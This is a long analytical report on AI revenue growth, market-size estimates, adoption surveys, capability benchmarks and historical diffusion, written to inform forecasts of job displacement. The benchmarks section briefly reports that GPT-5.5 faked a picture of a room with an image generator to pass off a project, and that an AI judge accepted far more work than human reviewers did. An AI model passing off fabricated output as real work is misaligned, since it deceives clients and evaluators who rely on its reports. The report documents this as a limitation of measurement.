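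Reports of OpenAI's current sales pace conflict. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with the finances who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the annualised figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before. The lower figure is closer to the quarterly revenue, which works out to $40 billion a year. A growing company could plausibly end the quarter at a pace of $50 billion, but a pace of $70 billion would be 75% above the quarter's average. The sources for the higher figure may have used a broader definition, such as one that counts signed contracts before the customer pays.

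Adding the two companies together removes the effect of one taking customers from the other. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a commentary for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) put the companies' combined run-rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. That run-rate had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. They note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100% a year. The table below extends their comparison to the end of October, using year-end figures for OpenAI from *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) and the lower of the two recent estimates.

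| Date | Anthropic run-rate | OpenAI run-rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About $1 billion | About $6 billion | $7 billion |
| August 2025 | Over $5 billion | $13 billion | $18 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $20 billion | $29 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | About $50 billion | $121 billion |
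| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | About $50 billion | $131 billion |

Combined sales more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, already matching the growth in all of 2025. Most of the 2026 growth came before August. From August through October, the total rose by about 25%, a pace that would multiply it by roughly 2.4 in a year.

The sum may also mix two accounting methods. Fortune (2026) cautions that the companies may not calculate their run-rates in the same way. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the model's maker can report either the customer's whole payment (gross) or only the part it receives (net). Futurum Group argued before the filing that Anthropic's gross reporting inflates its revenue compared with companies that report net. The choice of method affects comparisons of revenue between companies much more than it affects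 growth, as long as each company keeps to one method.

### Application companies and the share that comes from coding

Sales in the application layer are much smaller. In a survey of 68 AI suppliers that ran to May 2026, Dubach found $21.2 billion of disclosed annualised revenue from AI applications. Established software companies accounted for $17.5 billion, and private companies founded around AI for only $3.7 billion. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had about $2 billion. If he counted all of that in the application layer, as seems likely, the other private AI companies in the survey, including Harvey, which sells to lawyers, and Glean, which sells workplace search, had about $1.7 billion between them.

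Among the established companies, Salesforce had $800 million from Agentforce, Workday $400 million, the security company Zscaler $400 million, Adobe $250 million from its image generator Firefly, and Box $118 million. The subscription software market exceeds $400 billion a year, so the application layer came to about 5% of it. Dubach concludes that ordinary software customers were not yet becoming AI customers at scale in disclosed revenue. He allows that bundles may hide some of this conversion, because accounting rules do not require companies to report AI sales separately.

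As of May 2026, sales in the application layer were consistent with Acemoglu's view that most industries lack ready-made AI products. The evidence isn't decisive, because a large insurer, for example, can build its own product directly on a general model, and its payments then appear in the model layer. Excluding resales, Dubach put revenue from model access at $39.6 billion, nearly twice the revenue from applications.

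These companies' business terms are also less visible than Anthropic's. A young application company can report fast growth in recurring revenue while passing much of each payment on to a model supplier, and before many of its first customers are due to renew. A forecaster would also need its gross margin and twelve-month retention to use its sales as evidence of displaced work.

Programming clearly accounts for a large share of AI revenue, but the exact share is uncertain. Futurum Group credits Anthropic's growth in early 2026 mainly to business adoption and to Claude Code. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that US businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. The breakdown that Dubach reproduces combines general-purpose and coding applications into one $8.4 billion figure, which excludes programmers' share of the $12.5 billion that businesses spent on direct access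 to models. Industry-specific products, such as those for health care or law, accounted for $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total. Programmers can check an AI system's output unusually easily, so growth that came mostly from coding would be much weaker evidence about nursing or accounting.

### Why published market totals differ forty-fold

Four estimates of AI spending or revenue in 2025 range from $37 billion to $1,478 billion. Dubach says they differ because they count different things.

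| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Generative AI that US businesses knowingly bought, from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
| Sum of suppliers' run-rates | $100–135 billion | AI sales of 68 companies worldwide, after removing most double counting |
| IDC, a research firm | $307 billion | AI software, services and hardware that organisations buy as packaged solutions |
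| Gartner, a research firm | $1,478 billion | All of these, plus chips, servers, and the full price of phones and computers with AI features |

Gartner's total includes $298 billion of smartphones. If a phone costs $1,200 and has an AI camera filter, Gartner counts the full $1,200 and IDC counts none of it. Companies that make generative AI models account for $14.2 billion of Gartner's total, or less than 1%.

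Dubach gets from Gartner's total to IDC's by subtracting $389 billion of devices, about $200 billion of broad services, $268 billion of servers and $232 billion of other software and equipment. These items fall about $80 billion short of the full difference, so the steps are approximate. He then subtracts customers' payments to resellers and consultants, leaving about $123 billion, the midpoint of the suppliers' range.

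When he drops private companies' claims and keeps only figures from official filings or executives' statements to investors, $63.2 billion remains. Finally, he removes sales outside the United States and sales of older kinds of AI, which brings the total close to Menlo's figure. He concedes that some of this agreement is coincidence, because a survey of buyers won't exactly match a sum of sellers' accounts.

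Gartner's total is a poor basis for forecasting job displacement because it includes purchases that hand no paid work to a machine, such as a replacement for a broken phone that happens to come with AI features. Dubach recommends it for judging whether AI is changing the economy, arguing that money spent at the till is the relevant signal. Menlo's definition is closer to what such a forecast needs, since it covers products that businesses chose to buy for their AI. IDC's larger total even includes pay for some jobs that AI creates, because $60–80 billion of the difference between that total and the suppliers' revenue goes to consulting and installation.

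The totals also went out of date quickly. Dubach counted $19 billion in revenue for Anthropic, which he classed as weaker evidence because the figure came from remarks by the company's chief executive. Anthropic has since reported revenue in a filing that annualises to $68 billion. That is more than the $63.2 billion he counted for all the suppliers with well-documented sales, although some of Anthropic's revenue would overlap with sales that Amazon and Google report.

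### How one payment becomes several revenues

Double counting gets worse when a payment passes through more than two companies. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a product that answers its customers' questions. The product's maker pays a cloud company $50 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $10 and passes $40 to the company that built the model.

| Company | Reported revenue | Amount it keeps |
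|---|---|---|
| Product's maker | $100 | $50 |
| Cloud company | $50 | $10 |
| Model company | $40 | $40 |
| Total | $190 | $100 |

The reported revenues add up to $190, though the bank spent only $100. If the model company reports gross revenue, its figure is $50 and the total is $200. Counting only what the final customer pays gives the correct total of $100, as does adding up what each company keeps after paying the next one.

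The overlaps between companies' reported AI revenues are large. Dubach estimates that $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion in annualised AI sales also appeared in OpenAI's revenue, and assumes a similar overlap of $7 billion between Anthropic and the cloud companies. Chip sales add far more overlap, because the chip makers' customers are mostly other companies in his survey. The suppliers he surveyed reported about $386 billion in total, but only $131 billion without the chip makers.

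Double counting inflates the level of AI revenue but not necessarily its growth rate. If the double-counted share of sales stays constant, the inflated total and the true total grow at the same rate. The error therefore matters little for judging how fast AI is spreading, but it matters a great deal for converting a revenue total into a number of jobs.

### Better models or wider use

You and Bye ask whether the growth comes from progress, meaning better models, or from diffusion, meaning wider use of existing models. Growth from diffusion slows after a few years as a product reaches the customers who want it, while growth from progress can continue as long as models keep improving and each improvement opens up new uses.

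The history fits a mixture of the two. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's revenue more than tenfold, to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed in 2024, when revenue tripled. You and Bye think coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run-rate more than tripled in the next quarter. On this view, revenue follows a series of stacked S-curves, and its future depends on how many more thresholds lie ahead, such as agents that can take over large projects or most office work outside programming.

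In the task-based formula, diffusion only makes displacement happen sooner, while progress also increases the total. Two forecasters who see the same revenue growth could therefore reasonably disagree about how many jobs AI will eventually displace.

Anthropic's retention figure is some evidence that progress in the models contributed to revenue growth. Customers who already used its models a year earlier increased their spending ninefold, which is easier to explain if the models became able to do more. But diffusion within a company, as a tool spreads from one team to all of them, could also raise spending.

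Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of its rivals, and The Information credits OpenAI's recovery that quarter to demand for its newer models and business products. Customers evidently move their spending when models improve. That could mean better models create new uses, or only that customers move existing work away from the second-best supplier. But both companies grew by nearly half that quarter, so customers did more than switch between them.

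Anthropic warns in its amended filing that future models may soon meet its internal definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. The company has a commercial interest in that expectation, and faster research would still have to produce models that are useful in new kinds of work.

Even if models stopped improving, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while as existing models spread. They estimate that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

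AI revenue is small compared with the world economy. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at about $200 billion a year and describe it as about one-thousandth of world output. World output is above $110 trillion, so $200 billion is closer to one part in 600, and their fraction better fits the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On either figure, AI revenue could grow very fast for several years and still be a small share of world spending.

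They also calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the current world economy in about six years. They use this to show that either growth slows well before then or AI remakes the economy, and that each further year of tripling makes the second outcome somewhat more likely. They don't offer continued tripling as a reasonable forecast.

### How durable the revenue is

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its growth will slow and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", IANS reports. Companies selling shares routinely include such warnings, and Mowshowitz calls many of them boilerplate. The way customers pay is more informative. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, Franzen notes, so customers can cut their spending within weeks by using the models less.

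Usage fees show that customers are running the models, but not whether they have moved beyond trials. A firm that spends $200,000 on an experiment adds as much to revenue as one that spends the same amount using AI for part of its daily work, but only the second is likely to change its staffing. The retention figure suggests that customers from 2025 have, on average, gone well beyond trials. Retention can't yet be measured in the same way for those who joined in 2026.

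The third-quarter slowdown has possible causes besides weaker demand. Mowshowitz mentions a seasonal dip in use over the summer. A shortage of computing may also have limited sales. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than cloud companies would provide. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It would have had less reason to pay that premium if it had too few customers, though it also needs computing to train new models. The 14% rise in October suggests that demand had not run out.

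OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes.

Buyers' sensitivity to cost is another constraint. Nolan reads Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts and discounts as a possible sign that competitors are forcing prices down. Dubach finds that the price of sending text to the leading models fell by about 96% between February 2023 and October 2025. The decline then stopped, and in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost twice as much for input as GPT-5 had. Higher prices raise revenue only if customers accept them instead of switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Higher prices also reduce the savings from replacing paid work with AI, so they could raise revenue while making displacement less likely.

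AI suppliers have little room to wait for slower customers. Computing cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from ten times revenue in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). The company has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could absorb a bad year, but its plans depend on growth.

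AI revenue across the industry is also small compared with capital spending. In May 2026 five large technology companies planned about $690 billion of capital spending for the year, and the $63.2 billion of well-documented AI revenue that Dubach counted was 9.2% of that. He estimates that the equivalent figure was about 28% at the peak of the 1990s telecommunications boom. He notes that the comparison is less stark than it looks because new data centres take 18 to 24 months to earn revenue and perhaps only $400–500 billion of the spending was for AI. If revenue still fell short, companies would probably build less and charge more. Sales could then stall for lack of finance even though the technology still worked, so a stall would not prove that AI had reached the limit of the work it could take over.

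## What tests, surveys and usage records show about adoption

Sales measure the diffusion lag only indirectly. A forecaster can measure it more directly by finding out when AI systems became able to do a kind of work, and how many firms and workers now use them for it. Researchers have used realistic tasks to test what AI systems can do. They estimate how many firms and workers use them from surveys and AI suppliers' usage records, which give widely different results.

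### What AI systems can do at work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models realistic written versions of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. In more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

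Those averages include small and old models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models of spring 2024 gave usable answers about 60% of the time, and the best models of late summer 2025 just over 70%. At that pace, success rates on most of the tasks would reach 88–97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because developers may not be able to keep adding computing power as quickly as before.

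AI models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, and newer models improved on short and long tasks at a similar pace. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect AI to improve gradually across most written work, rather than suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another. Workers would then have more warning, but fewer safe occupations to move into.

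The test was easier than a job in several ways. The researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They put all the necessary information in the prompt, whereas an employee often has to find it first, and they asked for no more than 700 words. Even on this test, they estimated that the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

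AI systems do much worse on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5 hours, and had an average price of $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the test came out in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

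Better models explain only part of this sixfold rise. The original runs had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had up to $150 and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. An employer could buy the same extras, so the score is still informative, but it is little help in judging whether the work is worth automating. If every project had used the full $150, each acceptable one would have cost about $950 in computing, well above the average price a freelancer charged. Most projects cost less than $150, but an employer would also have to pay someone to tell the good results from the bad.

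Checking AI work is hard to automate. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human reviewers, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human reviewers did. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

Success rates of 70% on written tasks and 16% on projects are compatible because the standards differ. The first counts any answer that a manager could use, while the second requires a complete set of files at least as good as a professional's. Neither covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end. The Remote Labor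 Index also leaves out work with clients, including customer service, where many forecasters expect the earliest losses. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, the company Mercor found that only 208 of 923 occupations had even one task covered by five or more questions in tests of AI agents.

The diffusion lag therefore starts at different times for different tasks. Since at least 2024, employers have had systems that get short written tasks right more often than not. For long projects that end in finished drawings or videos, the lag has barely begun, so low use of AI on those projects is not evidence of slow adoption.

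### Why adoption rates range from 18% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three US surveys whose adoption rates for late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The table adds Gallup's survey of workers, from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and a four-country study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which was revised in October (Orrell, 2026, *THE DAILY SCRAPE*). The newest Census rate comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the employment-weighted Census rate comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

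| Survey | Question | Sample | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, by firm | Did the business use AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks? | 1.2 million businesses in rotation; about 20,000 replies a round | 24.6% of firms, September–October 2026 |
| US Census Bureau, by employment | The same | The same survey, with more weight on large employers | 32% of employment, November 2025–January 2026, when the rate by firm was 18% |
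| Atlanta Fed | Does the firm use AI, and does it use language models? | Senior leaders of US firms, asked once | 78% of employment for any AI, 54% for language models, November 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Does the firm currently use AI, and for what? | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% of firms in the March 2026 version, 78% in the October revision |
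| Real-Time Population Survey | Does the person use generative AI for work? | US adults, surveyed online | 41% of the workforce, November 2025 |
| Gallup | How often does the person use AI at work? | US employees | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily, third quarter of 2026 |

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. If an economy had 99 shops with five workers each, none of which used AI, and one bank with 5,000 workers that did, the adoption rate would be 1% by firm and 91% by employment. The US economy is less extreme, but firms with at least 250 workers still make up only 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the Census data that 40.7% of these large firms used AI by October 2026, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four workers.

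Allen thinks such differences in weighting and sampling are probably the main reason for the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed rates. The later Census working paper suggests that weighting explains less than he thought. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys.

The definition of AI probably explains some of the rest. In the Atlanta Fed survey, 24% of employees worked at firms that used some kind of AI but no language models. A firm can count as an adopter because it has an older system that predicts sales or spots fraud, though such systems have little to do with the revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI. The results also depend on who answers the survey. About a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Senior executives may know more, but Allen suggests they may also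 feel pressure to report using it.

The Census rate probably understates adoption somewhat. In the Census survey, firms with 41% of all employment reported that their workers used AI for their tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used it, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of workers did in most occupations. Some businesses apparently don't know, or don't report, that their staff use AI.

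The two highest rates also don't independently confirm each other, because Yotzov and colleagues gathered their data with several central banks, including the Atlanta Fed. The World Bank's rate for US firms, which Orrell reports as 42.7%, falls in between.

Changes in a survey's wording can look like sudden adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, distinguishes a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells from one that has only automated its customer service. The old wording fits the first much better. About 10% of firms said yes in September 2025, and 17.3% did after the Bureau broadened the question to any business function. The rise from 9.3% to 23% in Goldman Sachs's reports spans this change. Results may shift again, because since 19 October 2026 the Bureau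 has asked about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The 24.6% in the table comes from the last round that used the old name.

The adoption rate weighted by employment is a better starting point for a displacement forecast than the share of firms using AI, because most jobs are in large firms. As Allen suggests, the Atlanta Fed's 78% is best read as an upper limit on the share of workers who have access to AI at work.

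### The gap between possible and observed use

Usage records don't depend on what respondents know or admit. In a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people used Claude. They took the theoretical ratings from the 2023 exposure study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, which scored a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise.

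To measure actual use, the researchers counted a theoretically possible task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated tasks counted in full, and tasks in which Claude only assisted a person counted half. The researchers then averaged these task scores for each of about 800 occupations, weighted by the time workers spend on each task, and called the result observed exposure.

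AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was 33%. Office and administrative work had a theoretical score of 90%, and its observed exposure was also much lower. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no measurable observed exposure.

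The difference between 94% and 33% is only a rough measure of the diffusion lag. Massenkoff and McCrory had usage data only for Claude, so work that programmers did with a rival's model counts as work without AI. Their measure also gives assisted tasks half the weight of automated ones, so programmers who used Claude as an assistant for every task would have an observed exposure of 50%. Both limitations make the gap look larger than it is. However, the theoretical scores describe the models of early 2023, and a newer assessment might raise them in occupations where they were low, which would widen the gap there.

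Some of the gap is still real. For example, the 2023 study rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw anyone do it with Claude. Legal limits and the need for special software or human checking can all delay use, and economic history gives some idea of how long such delays last.

Observed AI use seems to predict slower forecast job growth in an occupation slightly better than theoretical exposure does. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of an occupation's job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical scores alone don't correlate with the forecasts. This compares one prediction with another, so it isn't evidence that AI has reduced employment.

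Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and among the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their method could miss job losses that changed the gap by less than about one percentage point, but it would have picked up a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, which they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers".

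Hiring of young workers may have slowed in occupations highly exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in these occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, compared with the trend in unexposed occupations. The result was barely statistically significant, and there was no such decline among workers over 25. Young people's unemployment rate stayed flat, perhaps because those who weren't hired kept their old jobs or went back to school. The finding agrees with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but other causes that affected the same occupations could also explain both results.

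Anthropic sells the product that these researchers measured. It could benefit from a finding that AI has done little harm so far, and equally from evidence that its product replaces expensive work. The unemployment data come from a government survey, so outside researchers can repeat that part of the study.

### Splitting revenue growth into breadth and intensity

Adoption surveys help explain revenue growth because revenue is the product of two things:

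*revenue = number of buyers × average spending per buyer*

AI revenue from firms equals the number of firms using AI multiplied by their average spending, so the growth factors of the two also multiply. Suppose revenue triples while the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 25%. If the total number of firms is steady, the number of adopters grows by a factor of 1.39, and spending per adopter grows by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.39, or about 2.2. Most of the revenue growth in this example therefore comes from higher spending per adopter.

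The same pattern is stronger in recent figures. The Census rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a factor of 1.4. The combined run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about 4.5 times in the first ten months of 2026, which implies that spending per adopter more than tripled. This estimate is rough because the companies also sell to consumers and to customers abroad, and some firms in the survey use free products or buy from other suppliers. But those errors would have to be very large for new adopters to be the main source of growth. Anthropic's retention figures also suggest that growth came mainly from higher spending per adopter.

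Spending per buyer can rise because more people in a firm use AI, because each person uses it more often, or because each use takes more computing. In 2025, the increase in computing per use seems to have mattered most. Allen reports that the share of US workers using generative AI on the job grew by 31% in the year to November 2025, and the share using it daily grew by 32%. Daily users therefore remained about three in ten of all users, in a year when the two companies' combined run-rate roughly quadrupled. Coding agents, which can run for hours on one person's instruction, could produce this pattern.

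More recently, daily use has also grown, though most employees still do not use AI every day. Gallup found that 8% of employees used it daily in mid-2025 and 16% in the third quarter of 2026.

Most adopters use AI narrowly. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Two thirds use it only to assist workers with their tasks. In the four-country survey, the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

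How deeply firms build AI into their operations may matter more for jobs than how widely their workers use it. The Census researchers found that firms that used AI in more functions, and invested more in fitting it into their operations, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report this, once the researchers accounted for the other two factors. These are correlations, and firms already planning to cut staff may have invested more in AI. Still, the results suggest that giving every worker a chatbot is a weaker sign of displacement than automating a process in one department.

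When AI spending is concentrated in one occupation, growth in total revenue is a poor guide to adoption in others. For example, an AI supplier might earn $60 million from programmers and $40 million from everyone else one year, then $250 million and $50 million the next. Its total revenue would triple, but its revenue from outside programming would grow by only a quarter.

Whether other occupations will follow depends on why programming went first. Acemoglu thinks programmers are an exception because of their skill with the models. Tests by Mertens and colleagues offer some support for the view that they are not. Models gave usable answers to 63.9% of tasks in office and administrative work, but only 55.6% in computer and mathematical work, where the tasks were much longer. Low ability on written tasks is therefore probably not holding back use in offices. If the obstacle is a lack of suitable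 products or a need to reorganise, spending there could rise quickly once firms overcome it. Fast growth in programming shows that this is possible, but not how many years it will take.

### Profits, pilots and reported job cuts

Many firms have moved beyond trials, large ones much more often than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Coding again stood out, with 31% of large enterprises scaling software coding agents.

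Profits have changed less. In the same survey, the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Orrell summarises charts by Torsten Slok of Apollo, which show that profit margins and revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest US technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Those seven include companies that sell AI or the equipment for it, so their profits are weak evidence of how AI affects the companies that use it.

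A survey that measures only profit can't show whether AI is displacing workers, because profits can stay flat either way. If a company replaces an $80,000 salary with $80,000 of AI services, a job disappears and profit stays the same. If competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers, its margin doesn't rise either. Profits could also be flat because the company is paying for AI that saves no time.

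*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question on how AI had affected a business's total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The percentages probably refer only to businesses that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change in the first round, when only about 5% of all businesses were using it. In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment over three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity.

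The Census percentages are shares of firms, not jobs, so a bank that cuts 5,000 posts has the same weight as a café that cuts one. A manager may also not think of an unfilled vacancy as an effect of AI, and a firm that loses customers to a rival with better AI will probably blame the rival rather than AI.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study for Denmark's central bank, used wage records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further below their trends than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. Total employment barely changed because these firms employ so few people. Early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that their past growth doesn't capture, but a survey that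 asks managers whether AI has cut jobs could easily miss a change of this size.

Executives expect larger effects soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. US employees answering the same question expected a 0.5% increase. In the October revision, more than 40% of firms expected AI to change their headcount, up or down, so the executives' small average prediction could combine substantial cuts at some firms with new hiring at others. Firms have already budgeted some of the money for a larger effect. Orrell reports that a subgroup of the US respondents expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. For 100 million employees, that would be $200 billion, as much as You and Bye's estimate for the entire generative AI market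 worldwide, so the subgroup must either spend far more than most firms or count much more than AI subscriptions and usage fees.

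## What history and theory say about adoption speed

Firms can raise their AI budgets within weeks, but they usually need much longer to reorganise work around a new tool. Economic historians have studied this delay in American factories, which took more than forty years to replace most of their steam power with electricity.

### How factories switched to electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use. Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

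Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The biggest change came when they gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. Builders could then leave out the heavy overhead shafts, put up lighter single-storey factories, and place machines in the order materials passed through them.

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and 11% in 1904, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The share rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

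The effect on work was just as late. Devine's figures imply that factory output rose by 41% between 1909 and 1919, while hours worked rose by 25%. Over the next ten years, output rose by 64% and hours fell by 5%. Electricity can't explain all of this change. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to save labour whatever powered their machines.

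David and Wright argue that factory owners waited so long to electrify mainly because it didn't pay to scrap a factory that still worked. The old plant was already paid for, so a new one had to save enough to cover the whole cost of building it. Electricity also remained expensive until large regional power companies replaced small local generators, which they could do only after escaping regulation by town governments. Many firms built their new plants only when investment boomed in the 1920s.

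Sales of electric motors would have been a poor guide to the timing of the productivity surge. In David's figures, the share of factory power that came from motors on the factory floor grew by about 26% a year from 1899 to 1914, a roughly 33-fold increase before the surge began. David points out that a new technology probably spreads fastest at the start, whereas a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after adoption passes the halfway mark.

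He also warns against using electrification to predict the course of a later technology. The delay depended on decisions by firms and governments, and he sees "nothing foreordained" about how such a process unfolds. Electrification is good evidence that firms can buy a technology decades before they reorganise around it, but the length of that delay can't be used as an estimate for AI.

### The productivity J-curve

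*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why a useful technology can seem to make firms less productive at first. A firm that adopts it has to train staff, write new procedures and adapt its software. This work is an investment, but company accounts and national statistics mostly don't count it as one.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year.

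| Stage | Workers making the product | Workers reorganising the firm | Output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Investment | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Payoff, if the firm grows | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Payoff, if sales stay the same | 83 | 0 | 100 | 1.2 |

The process has four steps:

1. The firm buys AI and moves ten people from production to reorganising its work.
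2. Output falls. Statisticians count the ten workers' time but not the training and procedures they produce, so productivity seems to drop.
3. The reorganisation starts to pay off. Output per worker rises, and statisticians overestimate the improvement in technology because they can't see the earlier investment behind it.
4. Once the unrecorded investment and the stock of past investment grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

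The initial drop and later rise give the curve its J shape. The theory is about productivity, but the example also has a consequence for jobs. The firm pays its AI supplier throughout the investment stage while still needing all 100 workers, and it needs fewer only in the last row. Early on a J-curve, we would therefore expect AI revenue to rise while profits and employment stay flat.

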